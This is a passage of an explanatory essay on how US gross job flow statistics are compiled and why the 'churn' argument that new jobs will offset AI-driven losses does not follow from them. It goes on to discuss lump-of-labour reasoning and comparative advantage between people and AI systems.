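# Why gross job flow accounting may mislead about transformative AI

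## Gross job flows and what they count

Gross job flows are the total number of jobs that employers add and the total number they cut over a given period. Statisticians count the additions (gross job gains) at workplaces that open or grow, and the cuts (gross job losses) at workplaces that close or shrink. In the United States, each total now exceeds seven million jobs a quarter, and the two are usually nearly equal. Economists often call this simultaneous creation and destruction of jobs "churn".

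Many economists and commentators reason that AI (artificial intelligence) will not lastingly reduce the work available to people, because job losses have always been large and new jobs have always offset them. This churn argument starts from official statistics on gross job flows, so evaluating it requires knowing how statisticians produce those statistics.

### How the count works

The US figures come from *Business Employment Dynamics*, a programme that the Bureau of Labor Statistics launched in September 2003, with data going back to 1992. The Bureau built on academic work, notably the book *Job Creation and Destruction* (1996) by the economists Steven Davis, John Haltiwanger and Scott Schuh.

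The data come from the reports of employment and wages that most US employers must file every quarter for unemployment insurance tax. The agency links each workplace's reports over time and compares its headcount in the third month of one quarter with that in the third month of the next. It counts by "establishment", usually a single site with one main activity, so a chain with 200 shops counts as at least 200 establishments. It classifies each establishment whose headcount changed as an opening, an expansion, a contraction or a closing.

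A shop that changes owner could look like one closing and one opening unless its records are linked. The agency matches between 95 and 97 percent of continuing establishments by identification number. For the rest, it uses records of ownership changes, then similarities of name, address and phone number, then an analyst's judgement. It acknowledges that changes in the records can still inflate openings and closings.

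Suppose that over one quarter in a small town, a bakery grows from 10 people to 13, a clinic opens with 2, a warehouse shrinks from 20 to 16, and a bookshop with 3 staff closes. Gross job gains are 5, gross job losses are 7, and employment falls by 2, from 33 to 31. If an office of 50 people replaced half its staff with recruits who had quite different skills and ended the quarter with 50, it would add nothing to either flow.

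### The first quarter of 2026

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Summary* (2026), expanding workplaces added 5.900 million private-sector jobs between December 2025 and March 2026, and opening workplaces added 1.481 million, for gross job gains of 7.381 million. Contracting workplaces cut 5.829 million jobs and closing ones cut 1.464 million, for gross job losses of 7.293 million. The net employment change, gains minus losses, was 88,000. Employers added about 1,012 jobs for every 1,000 they cut.

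The agency calculates each flow's rate by dividing it by the average of employment at the start and end of the quarter, so growth from 100 jobs to 110 and a fall from 110 to 100 give the same percentage with opposite signs. Both flows came to 5.5 percent of private employment, which implies a base of roughly 133 million jobs. The 88,000 figure is less than a tenth of one percent of that base, and the published net rate is 0.0.

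More workplaces lost jobs (2.243 million) than gained them (2.198 million), according to the main page of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* programme. Employment still rose because growing workplaces added an average of about 3.4 jobs each, while shrinking ones lost about 3.3.

Net job change is a small difference between two large numbers, so small revisions to gains and losses can change it substantially. In October 2026 the agency revised its figures for the first quarter of 2025, raising gains by 1.7 percent and losses by 1.1 percent. This increased the net change from 210,000 to 262,000, or about 25 percent. The agency advises people who mainly want the net change to use its monthly payroll survey instead.

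The size of gross job flows also depends on whether jobs are counted by workplace or by firm, and over what period. If a retailer closes one branch and opens another across town, a count by workplace includes a loss and a gain, while a count by firm includes neither. In the July 2026 release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), gross job losses for the last quarter of 2025 were 7.245 million by workplace but 5.600 million by firm. Measuring over a longer period also reduces gross flows, since a site that cuts ten jobs in spring and restores them by winter has no loss over the year. Before seasonal adjustment, the net change over the same span is the same however the jobs are counted.

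The table compares the latest quarter with some earlier ones. The 2015 and 2020 figures come from the July release, and the others come from the October release.

| Quarter ending | Gross job gains (millions) | Gross job losses (millions) | Net change (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | 7.046 | 6.830 | +0.216 |
| June 2020 | 5.731 | 20.210 | −14.479 |
| September 2020 | 10.853 | 6.830 | +4.023 |
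| June 2025 | 7.598 | 7.893 | −0.295 |
| December 2025 | 7.859 | 7.250 | +0.609 |
| March 2026 | 7.381 | 7.293 | +0.088 |

Employers cut the same number of jobs, to the nearest thousand, in the quarter ending March 2015 as in the quarter ending September 2020, but employment grew by 216,000 in the 2015 quarter and by four million in the 2020 quarter. Employers can also add millions of jobs in a quarter when total employment collapses. They added 5.7 million in the spring of 2020, while the pandemic was closing much of the economy.

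### Why the accounts cannot forecast

Write $e_i$ for the number of jobs at workplace $i$ when the quarter begins and $e'_i$ for the number when it ends. Gross job gains $G$ are the sum of all the increases, and gross job losses $L$ are the sum of all the decreases:

$$G = \sum_i \max(e'_i - e_i,\, 0), \qquad L = \sum_i \max(e_i - e'_i,\, 0).$$

Every change is an increase, a decrease or zero, so subtracting the second sum from the first leaves the change in total employment:

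$$G - L = \sum_i e'_i - \sum_i e_i.$$

This is an identity, true by definition, so no forecast follows from it. It holds in booms and slumps, and it would hold in an economy on its way to having no jobs.

Suppose the job loss rate stays at its present 5.5 percent a quarter and the job gain rate falls to 5.0 percent. Employers would still add about six million jobs or more every quarter, and there would be no unusual wave of cuts in the data. But after five years, employment would be nearly a tenth lower.

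Gross job flow figures are useful in arguments about AI for giving a sense of scale. An announcement of 100,000 job cuts sounds enormous, but it amounts to about 1.4 percent of the gross losses in an ordinary quarter. The strongest support for the churn argument is that job gains have kept up with losses over the long run. But that only describes how employers have behaved so far, and the accounts contain no information about causes that would help predict whether they will continue to behave that way.

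### Three things called churn

Writers use the word "churn" for at least three different measurements. The churn argument concerns the one described so far, the flow of jobs at workplaces.

Others use "churn" to mean worker flows (hires, quits and layoffs). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes worker flows, which are changes that happen to individual workers, from job flows, which are changes that happen to establishments. If a barista quits and the café hires another, there has been one separation and one hire, but no job flow. The technical note to the Bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) uses "churn" in this sense, for the rates of hires and separations.

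Worker flows are much larger than job flows. Private employers made about 14.8 million hires from January to March 2026, twice the gross job gains for nearly the same period. There were about 14.6 million separations, including 8.8 million quits and 5.0 million layoffs and discharges. Gross job losses were 7.3 million, over two million more than layoffs and discharges. The two sources differ a little in dates and coverage, but the gap is wide enough to conclude that counting layoffs understates job loss, because many jobs disappear when someone quits or retires and the employer does not replace them.

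The remaining sense of "churn" is a shift in employment between occupations. The economists Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, calculated each occupation group's share of US jobs from 1880 onwards and used "churn" for the change in those shares. They found that 1990 to 2017 was the least disruptive period on record. ITIF (2017), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, had reached a similar result from 165 years of census data, defining job churn as "the rate at which some occupations expand while others contract". Researchers writing for Brookings used a related measure to track the occupational mix after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

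Job churn can be high while the mix of occupations changes little. From 2015 to 2017, at the end of a uniquely calm period for occupations, employers cut between 5.6 and 6.1 percent of private jobs every quarter. Similar jobs must have replaced most of these, as when one restaurant closes and another opens with the same kinds of cooks and waiters. The occupational mix can also change without adding to job flows, as when an office replaces half its staff with people who have other skills.

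The two main pieces of evidence for the churn argument measure different things. The figure of seven million jobs a quarter measures job flows. The historical example, the decline of farming from more than 40 percent of US workers in 1880 to about 3 percent by 1970, is an occupational shift. Citing both does not show that the ordinary turnover of restaurants and building sites is the process by which displaced farmers found work.

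### What the accounts leave out

Gross job flow data record a shop's closure the same way whether its owner retired, a rival undercut it or its customers started buying through a chatbot. The data therefore can't show how many of the 7.293 million lost jobs had anything to do with AI.

**Wages, hours and job quality.** Gross job flows are based on headcounts, so they don't reflect pay, hours or benefits, even though the underlying tax filings include wages. If one full-time job with a pension is lost and one part-time job without a pension is created, the net change is zero. An economy could therefore replace every job it lost and still leave most of its workers poorer.

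The agency tracks workplaces over time, not people. A job gained at a Texas hospital offsets a job lost at an Ohio insurance office, even if the person who lost the Ohio job never works again. The count also excludes the self-employed, government employees and most workers on small farms, so someone who loses a payroll job and turns to freelance work is no longer counted.

**Jobs never created.** Suppose a firm plans to hire thirty people, buys software and hires ten. The data will show a gain of ten and no loss. If AI mainly slows hiring, its effect will be a shortfall in gross gains that looks just like one caused by weak demand or high interest rates. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the net change in jobs fell by 521,000. Lower gains account for 478,000 of that, and losses barely moved. Low layoffs are good for people who have jobs but are a poor guide to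 the prospects of people looking for one. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin 2026) reports that in October 2026 employers laid off or discharged 1 percent of workers, close to a historic low, and hired at a rate of 3.4 percent.

### Terms for the argument about causes

To predict future job flows from past ones, an economist needs a theory of why employers create jobs and when they prefer machines to workers. Such theories rely on a few terms.

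A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, such as checking an invoice or lifting a patient. A job is a bundle of tasks that one worker carries out. Machines often take over some of a job's tasks and leave the rest, so automating a task need not eliminate a job.

A producer has an absolute advantage over another in making something if it can make more of it with the same resources. A translator who translates ten pages a day has an absolute advantage over one who translates six with the same equipment.

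A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if their opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative they give up, is lower than another producer's. This can be true even if they are worse at making it in absolute terms, so a person might keep a comparative advantage in some task over a machine that does everything better.

The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, and the rest goes to the owners of capital and land. The labour share can fall while employment and wages both rise, if other incomes rise faster.

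Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Because it is defined by its effects, a system could qualify without matching people at everything.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. In economic models of automation, it usually means technology that can do all the economically valuable work people do.

Full automation means that machines can do every task, whether or not it is profitable to use them for all of them. If the computing capacity that AI needs is scarce or expensive, employers may keep paying people for work that machines could do.

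## The argument that new jobs will replace the lost ones

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 70 percent of Americans said AI would mean fewer job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. The same article reports that the columnist Ezra Klein found economists quite sceptical of mass joblessness. Many sceptics rely on the churn argument.

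### The premises

In its strongest form, the argument has four premises.

1. Employers have always cut large numbers of jobs, and new technology has always been one of the reasons.
2. Over the long run, employers have added at least as many jobs as they cut, even when machines took over most of the work in an industry.
3. There is a known mechanism behind this. Automation raises productivity, which lowers prices or raises incomes. People spend the difference on other things, and supplying those things takes work.
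4. AI will raise productivity as earlier technologies did.

The conclusion is that new jobs will replace the ones AI eliminates, after a period of adjustment.

ITIF's *New Evidence Contradicts Myth that AI Is Destroying Jobs* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with lawyers. If AI automates routine legal tasks, legal services become cheaper. Clients spend what they save on restaurant meals, home renovations or health care, and businesses in those sectors hire more people. The think tank put the conclusion more flatly in November 2025, writing that outside a recession the number of jobs will always equal the number of workers.

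The four premises imply more spending and more work to be done, but not that people will do that work. To conclude that new jobs will replace the lost ones, advocates need a fifth premise, which they rarely state, that the process that creates jobs for people does not depend on which tasks machines can do.

In the lawyer example, the extra money reaches cooks and builders because restaurants and building firms need workers. If machines could also cook the meals and renovate the kitchens more cheaply, the same spending would buy more machine time. Prices would fall and demand would rise, as ITIF describes, but hiring might not rise.

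A defender can answer that two centuries of evidence support the fifth premise. Steam engines, electric motors and computers took over very different tasks, and employment grew after each. This is a fair inductive argument and the best support the premise has. But each of those technologies left people a wide range of tasks that machines couldn't do, so the record covers only partial automation. *Beyond Job Displacement*, from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, summarises an essay by the labour economist David Autor and the computer scientist Neil Thompson, who hold that the effect on jobs and wages depends on which tasks machines take over as well as how many.

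Advocates cite the small number of AI-related job losses, the falling rate of job loss, the history of earlier technologies, and recent counts of the jobs that AI has created.

### Small losses beside ordinary ones

The employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted an average of about 16,000 AI-related job cuts a month announced by US companies in the first eight months of 2026. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* (September 2026) compares this with the roughly 1.7 million workers whom US employers lay off in a typical month. The article's "churning jobs market" refers to worker flows, not job flows. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also reported 1.7 million layoffs for May 2026, so the announced AI cuts are about 1 percent of layoffs. ITIF's *AI's Job Impact* (2025) put the share for 2024 at 0.1 percent, with 12,700 jobs lost.

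This accurately describes 2026. Cuts of 16,000 a month add up to 192,000 a year, or about 0.14 percent of private-sector jobs. Layoff counts miss some of the effect, because human resources executives report that AI reduces hiring more than it causes layoffs, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. But the total is probably small.

Comparing job losses from AI with ordinary job losses is a misleading way to judge future losses. Employers create enough new jobs to replace nearly all ordinary losses within the same quarter. Losses that are not replaced add up over time, even if they are small compared with ordinary losses in any one quarter.

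Suppose AI eliminated 2 percent of private-sector jobs a year and nothing offset the loss. On a base of about 133 million jobs, the first year's loss would be 2.66 million, or 665,000 a quarter. That would raise quarterly gross job losses by about 9 percent, from the 7.293 million of early 2026 to 7.96 million. This is close to the 7.893 million that the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded in the spring of 2025, which few people regard as a crisis. But after five years, only $0.98^5 \approx 0.904$ of the original jobs would remain, a loss of nearly 13 million.

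| Unoffset loss (percent of private jobs a year) | Rise in quarterly gross job losses (percent) | Jobs gone after five years (percent) | Jobs gone after five years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (announced AI cuts, 2026) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 18.2 | 18.5 | 24.6 |

The two middle columns nearly match because ordinary job losses are 5.5 percent a quarter, or 22 percent a year. Each extra percentage point of annual loss therefore raises gross job losses by about 4.5 percent (1/22), and over five years it removes almost 5 percent of jobs.

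The table gives no reason to expect a 2 percent loss. Such a loss would also show up quickly in the net figures, since a shortfall of 665,000 jobs is more than twice the net loss of spring 2025. But someone who compared AI losses only with gross losses could keep finding them unremarkable until a tenth of all jobs had disappeared.

### The falling rate of job loss

In a November 2025 article, ITIF plotted quarterly job losses as a share of employment, using about 30 years of Bureau of Labor Statistics data. Apart from the pandemic, the share fell throughout. Personal computers, the internet and smartphones all spread during those decades, so the share should have risen if new technology destroyed jobs faster than before.

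The article's data stopped at the end of 2024, and ITIF suggested watching whether the job loss rate would jump as AI spread. So far it hasn't. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the rate between 5.5 and 6.0 percent in each of the five quarters to March 2026.

The falling rate of job losses is weaker evidence for replacement than it looks, though. The churn argument depends on strong job creation, and the rate of job gains must have fallen nearly as much as the rate of losses. If the quarterly loss rate had dropped by one percentage point while the gain rate stayed the same, employment would now be growing about 4 percentage points a year faster than it used to, and growth has not sped up by anything close to that.

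ITIF also called the falling line a decline in "occupational churn", but it measures job flows at workplaces. For shifts between occupations, a much longer series is that of Deming and colleagues. Their churn measure for a decade adds up the changes in the employment shares of 20 occupation groups, ignoring whether each change is up or down:

$$C = \sum_j \left| s_{j,\,t+10} - s_{j,\,t} \right|,$$

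where $s_{j,t}$ is the share of group $j$ in year $t$. Sales occupations, for example, fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022, which contributes 1.7 percentage points. Business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, which contributes 1.4.

On this measure, the most volatile period was 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points and transport's fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars displaced railways. The period from 1880 to 1900 also saw more change than any decade of the computer age, although the economists had to treat those two decades as one period because data for 1890 are missing. The low churn that began around 1990 ended with the pandemic. From 2010 to 2019, churn was lower than in almost any decade since the 1880s, but when the period is extended to 2022, it is higher than in any period since the 1970s. Deming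 and colleagues leave open whether AI contributed to the increase and whether the faster pace will last.

Their series is useful against the claim that the present is uniquely turbulent, but it can't test whether new jobs replace lost ones. It measures shares of employment, which always add up to 100 percent, so any share that one occupation loses must be gained by others, even if total employment is shrinking. An economy in which every occupation lost half its jobs would score zero on this measure. The economists chose shares to avoid confusing changes in the mix of occupations with changes in the size of the labour force.

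### Farm hands, travel agents and new job titles

Most statements of the churn argument rely on history. Greg Ip of *The Wall Street Journal* made the case in February 2026, pointing out that software employment, supposedly vulnerable to AI, was at a record high. Boston University's *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don't Bet on It Now* (2026) reproduces the headline of his article. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, has more examples.

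The firm starts with the long decline of farm employment. Farm output almost tripled during that decline, and later generations worked in factories, shops, hospitals and offices instead. After spreadsheets arrived, the United States lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, but the age-adjusted share of the population in work is about the same. The remaining agents earn 99 percent of the average private-sector wage, up from 87 percent.

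These are real cases of employment recovering from automation, on an enormous scale in farming. But they don't all support a16z's conclusions. The firm writes that the displaced travel agents found work elsewhere, but its only evidence is the steady national employment rate. That rate would look the same if many former agents had retired early and younger people had taken different jobs. Likewise, the two totals don't show how many bookkeepers became analysts.

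Past transitions were also slow. Deming and colleagues calculate that farming's share of employment fell by about 4 percentage points a decade between 1880 and 1970. Steam-powered threshing took half a century to spread after the 1860s, and by the early 1920s only half of US factory capacity ran on electricity. A farmer's children could take factory jobs without the farmer ever having to change occupation. If Amodei's five-year forecast were anywhere near correct, workers would have to change occupation several times within a single career.

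Online retail is a more recent case, and it suggests why new jobs have replaced lost ones. The number of retail sales workers fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023. Over the same decade the number of light delivery drivers rose by 29 percent, and employers added about a million stockers and order fillers, an increase of nearly 60 percent. Online shops automated the selling, and the new jobs appeared in fetching and delivering the goods, tasks that machines did badly.

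The most cited figure in the historical version of this argument is the estimate in *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) that roughly 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. a16z's version is that most new jobs created since 1940 didn't exist in 1940, but the estimate covers everyone employed in 2018.

The economists worked from an index that the US Census Bureau uses to classify the job descriptions people write on their forms. Each edition lists about 35,000 occupational titles. When census staff keep seeing a description that fits none of these titles, managers decide whether to add it. The economists compared successive editions to find new titles, and discarded those that were merely reworded. "Airplane designer" was added in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in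 2010.

A new title often marks an old activity that has become common enough to list. Sommeliers are an example, since people poured wine for a living long before 2010. The economists acknowledge this, and count a specialisation as new work if it requires new expertise or has grown beyond a niche.

The 60 percent is also approximate. The Census Bureau doesn't publish the number of people in each title, so the economists assumed that workers spread evenly across the titles within an occupation. If 40 of an occupation's 100 titles are new and it employs a million people, they assign 400,000 to new work. They checked the method against the full 1940 census, which contains individual answers. The number of workers in new titles rose with the share of new titles, but less than one for one, so the method may overstate new work in occupations with many new titles. A later paper by the same four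 economists puts 18 percent of US workers between 2011 and 2023 in jobs introduced since 1970, according to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work*. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the 60 percent includes work introduced as far back as the Second World War.

Even a rough 60 percent is a lot of new work. How well it supports the churn argument depends on why that work appeared, and Autor and colleagues have results on this that advocates seldom quote. They used software that measures similarity in word meaning to compare the text of every US utility patent issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation, one of the tasks workers do and the other of the products and services they produce.

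A patent close to the tasks counts as an automation innovation, since it may replace the worker. One example is a 1976 mail-processing machine, which the software matched to mail handlers. A patent close to the output counts as an augmentation innovation, since it may make the worker's services more valuable. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched an occupation that includes nail technicians. A patent can count as both kinds of innovation or as neither.

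Occupations with more augmentation patents later gained more new titles and more employment. Automation patents did not lead to new titles, and employment fell in the occupations exposed to them. The causation could run the other way, with growing occupations attracting inventors, so the economists also used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict later innovation, and found the same pattern. From 1980 to 2018, the second half of their period, automation seems to have reduced demand for labour more than before, while augmentation increased it no more than before. They caution that their measures are too imprecise to settle that last comparison.

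So the best evidence that new work has replaced old work is also evidence against the unstated premise. New work came from a particular kind of innovation and from rising demand for what an occupation produced, and it appeared more slowly where those were missing. A later section covers models of how technology can create tasks for people. Autor himself does not treat the historical record as a guarantee. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) allow that AI could end labour scarcity, though they don't expect it to end scarcity in general.

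### A million jobs created

The newest version of the argument relies on estimates of jobs AI has already created rather than on historical precedent. The Economist estimated in September 2026 that AI had created about a million US jobs, five times the roughly 200,000 AI-related layoffs since mid-2023. Other analysts had reached similar numbers using different methods. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, searched career histories for jobs that would not exist without AI and found about a million. LinkedIn counted about 640,000 new AI-specific jobs between 2023 and 2025.

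The Economist tracked five industries involved in building data centres, such as electrical contracting and equipment manufacturing, and found about 320,000 more jobs than trends in construction and manufacturing would predict. It also tracked the professions closest to AI, including software development, engineering and data science, and found about 730,000 more than the trend for professional work would predict, for a total of 1.05 million. The magazine concedes that AI didn't create all of these jobs, since firms also built other factories and upgraded the power grid.

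The tally of gains includes job growth above trend from any cause, while the tally of losses includes only layoffs explicitly linked to AI. A consistent tally would also include occupations that have fallen below trend. The Economist reports that employment has fallen by about 10 percent among customer-service workers since January 2023, and by roughly 15 percent among secretaries and administrative assistants, but the 200,000 figure excludes those declines. It judges that the million jobs more than offset weaker back-office hiring. They may, but the article doesn't count the jobs that firms never advertised.

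Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost and Those It May Disrupt* tries to estimate both job losses and gains by comparing occupations where AI substitutes for people with those where it assists them. It concludes that AI reduced US payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the past year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. It adds that the true loss is probably smaller, since the estimate doesn't fully capture data-centre construction or the extra demand from higher productivity. Whether AI has created more jobs than it has eliminated so far therefore depends heavily on data-centre construction.

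In December 2025, ITIF had published a smaller tally that also consisted mostly of construction jobs. ITIF credited AI with 119,900 jobs in 2024, of which over 110,000 were in building data centres and about 8,900 were in developing and running AI models. The construction estimate is based on about 1,500 on-site workers for each large centre, for up to three years.

Most construction workers leave once a data centre opens. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* notes that large projects often promise only a few dozen to a few hundred permanent staff. Construction can keep employing people as long as companies keep building, and spending on AI equipment and infrastructure is now about 500 billion dollars a year above its 2022 level. But steady spending supports a steady number of builders, so spending has to keep rising for construction to keep adding jobs as AI eliminates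 others.

These jobs are also weak evidence about the long run. Electricians and engineers are in demand because installing AI takes human labour, but the churn argument is about what happens after installation, when the systems are doing the work companies bought them to do. Railway booms needed many people to lay track, and the number of track-layers was a poor guide to how many people would later work in transport.

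The professional jobs are better evidence, since many of them involve using AI rather than constructing buildings for it. The Economist also finds 11 percent more paralegals in 2025 than in 2023, while total employment grew about 2.5 percent, even though paralegals were thought to be especially exposed to AI. Cheaper legal work may have led clients to buy more of it. ITIF's 2026 article cites a study by Kharazian and colleagues with a similar result for whole firms. Companies that used AI intensively had 10.2 percent more employees after two years, and 12 percent more at entry level, while those that used it sparingly showed no significant change.

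ITIF reads this as strong evidence that AI complements workers. The evidence does count against the idea that heavy users of AI are already cutting staff. But expanding firms may be the most inclined to invest in AI. A firm that grows by taking customers from a rival can also add staff while the rival cuts jobs, so any conclusion about total employment has to count the changes at both firms.

### The lump of labour

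Advocates of this argument say that warnings about AI commit the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so any work a machine does is lost to people. Governments have acted on this belief, for instance by lowering the retirement age to free up jobs for the young.

The name goes back to David Schloss, a British economist of the late nineteenth century. In an account by the economist Daniel Susskind that the blog Angry Bear reproduces, Schloss considered a worker who used a machine to make washers, the small metal discs that go under screws. Schloss argued that the worker was not taking work from his colleagues. As the worker produced more, washers would become cheaper and customers would buy more of them, so his colleagues would have more work.

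The same reasoning applies to the whole economy. People who produce more also earn more, and they spend what they earn, so extra supply tends to bring extra demand. Angry Bear's *The Poverty of Fallasophy* quotes a textbook-style statement of this idea, which economists call Say's law. a16z relies on it when it writes that human wants are far from fixed. In a footnote, the firm accepts that demand for particular things can run out, since a household has little use for a third car, but it considers it absurd that demand for cognition could.

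The blogger Sandwichman (2018) objects that critics accuse their opponents, without evidence, of assuming that the amount of work is fixed. The complaint is fair in the case of AI. Some people who fear for jobs do assume this, but the more careful warnings don't depend on it.

Susskind accepts that the amount of work grows but, as the Australian magazine HRM reports, he warns that people may not be best placed to do the additional work. He calls the inference that more work means more work for people the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". Satellite navigation makes some drivers better at their jobs today, but in a driverless car it would make the machine more efficient instead.

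The disagreement is easier to see with two quantities. Let $W$ be all the work that customers want done, measured in the hours people would need to do it, and let $s$ be the share that people actually do. Then the work left for people is

$$H = sW.$$

The lump-of-labour fallacy is to assume that the total amount of work, $W$, is fixed, so that any fall in the human share, $s$, must reduce the amount of human work, $H$. Schloss argued that machines make $W$ grow. But it is also a mistake to infer that $H$ must grow whenever $W$ does. If the total amount of work doubled over a decade while the human share fell from 100 percent to 40 percent, people would have a fifth less work than before. Human work grows only if the total grows proportionally faster than the human share shrinks. a16z's evidence about limitless wants is evidence about $W$, and its argument about $s$ rests on the historical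 record.

Susskind (2026) argues in *A World Without Work* that this record has been good because machines substitute for people in some tasks but raise the demand for people in others, an effect he calls the complementing force. In his view, earlier generations worried too much because they noticed the substitution and underestimated the complementing force, which is harder to see. Susskind (2025) calls the resulting era, when there was always enough demand for human work, the Age of Labour.

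He argues that technological progress could weaken the force that has protected workers. Cheaper production in some tasks can raise demand for people in others, but as machines take on more tasks, fewer are left where this can happen. If the force does weaken, he expects demand for human work to decline gradually rather than collapse. He treats this as a possibility, not a forecast, and distinguishes it from the more familiar problem in which jobs exist but displaced workers lack the skills to do them or live in the wrong place.

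Susskind's case depends on $s$ falling a long way, and it might not. In *What Will Remain for People to Do* he argues that some paid tasks would be left for people even if AI could perform every economically useful task more productively. Some would remain because customers prefer a human, some because people want human judgement in moral decisions, and others because people would keep a comparative advantage in them. Defenders of the churn argument could use this to keep their conclusion without assuming that some tasks will always be beyond machines.

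## What comparative advantage guarantees, and what it does not

The idea that people would keep working even if machines outdid them at everything comes from the theory of international trade. David Ricardo set out the theory in 1817 in "On Foreign Trade", a chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He supposed that a given amount of cloth took 100 English workers a year to make, and a given amount of wine took 120. In Portugal the cloth took 90 workers and the wine 80. Portugal was better at both, but Ricardo reasoned that it should make wine and buy cloth from England, because its workers could get more cloth by selling wine than by weaving. England would gain too, because it could trade cloth that took 100 workers to make for wine that would have taken 120 of its own workers.

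### A person and an AI system

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draw 20 designs or write 40 letters, and a person can draw one design or write eight letters. The AI is 20 times as productive at designs and five times as productive at letters. But the AI gives up half a design for each letter it writes, while the person gives up only an eighth of a design, so the person has the comparative advantage in letters.

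The AI and the person both work eight hours a day. At first they work separately. The AI spends six hours on designs and two on letters, and the person spends four hours on each. Then the person switches to letters for the whole day, and the AI writes only enough letters to keep the total at 112.

| | AI's owner: designs | AI's owner: letters | Person: designs | Person: letters | Total designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
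| Working separately | 120 | 80 | 4 | 32 | 124 |
| Specialising, before trade | 136 | 48 | 0 | 64 | 136 |
| After swapping 32 letters for 8 designs | 128 | 80 | 8 | 32 | 136 |

Together they produce 12 more designs a day and the same number of letters. The AI's owner gains eight of those designs, and the person gains four. If the AI became ten times faster at producing both goods, it would still give up half a design for each letter it wrote, and the person could still make the same trade.

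In the table, a letter trades for a quarter of a design, but any price between an eighth and a half would benefit both sides. The price within that range depends on the market. Restrepo (2025) points out in *We Won't be Missed* that when one producer is very large, it goes on making both goods, and its opportunity cost sets the price. If there were many AI systems and few people, a letter would therefore sell for half a design. The person would get 16 designs for the 32 letters and keep the whole gain from trade.

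### What the theorem assumes

The two producers gain from trade only if their opportunity costs differ. If the AI were exactly five times as productive at both goods, both producers would give up the same amount of the other good to write a letter, and neither would gain from trading.

Trading must also take less time than it saves. The 12 extra designs would take the AI 36 minutes to produce. If instructing the person and correcting the letters took longer than that each day, the AI's owner would do better to skip the trade.

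The theorem of comparative advantage assumes that both producers are fully employed and compares what they could make, so it does not show that everyone in a labour market will find work.

It also assumes that tasks can move freely between people and AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) examines a case where they can't. In its model, a job is a sequence of steps, and the human has the comparative advantage on a step if doing it by hand costs less than using AI for that step alone. Suppose a person does a step in five minutes, while instructing an AI to do it and checking the result takes six. On its own, the step should go to the person. But if AI also does the steps before and after it, one check at the end can cover all three, and handing the middle step back to a person would add a check. The paper includes a proof that, however large the human's advantage on a step, there are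 possible neighbouring steps that would make it cheaper to leave the step to AI.

The condition of comparative advantage that matters most for AI is that each producer has a fixed quantity of resources, which nobody can convert into more of the other producer. Ricardo was explicit about this, writing that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would be better off if England's cloth-making capital and labour moved to Portugal, so that "the wine and the cloth should both be made in Portugal." He thought this rarely happened because investors distrusted foreign governments and disliked leaving home. He expected capital within one country to go wherever it earned most, as it did between London and Yorkshire.

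People and AI systems mostly work within the same economies, so the barrier to moving capital between countries in Ricardo's example doesn't separate them. An employer can stop paying a salary and rent chips with the money. Technology companies can also increase the supply of AI by building more data centres, whereas Ricardo's example holds each country's resources fixed.

### Smith's argument from scarce compute

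The economics blogger Noah Smith applied Ricardo's reasoning to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (March 2024). He accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but still thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs, many of them much like those of 2024.

Smith's example is a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from deals. He argues that AI's compute is limited in the same way as the venture capitalist's time. However fast companies build chips, the amount of compute at any moment is finite, and human brains and muscles use none of it.

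In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute can produce $2,000 an hour as an electrical engineer. With the AI as engineer and the human as doctor, the two produce $2,200 an hour. Swapping jobs would raise the total only if the human produced more than $1,200 an hour as an engineer. So the human keeps the medical job, although the AI is five times as productive in it.

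Smith's claim that the job would be well paid relies on growth. He suggests that if AI raised income per person to 10 million dollars, customers wouldn't hesitate to pay 2,000 dollars for a doctor's appointment or 300 for a haircut.

The example works only while there is too little compute to do all the engineering worth 2,000 dollars. Owners of compute will tend to fill the most valuable uses first. Once that engineering is done, the next best alternative might be worth 600 dollars, and the AI would then earn more as a doctor.

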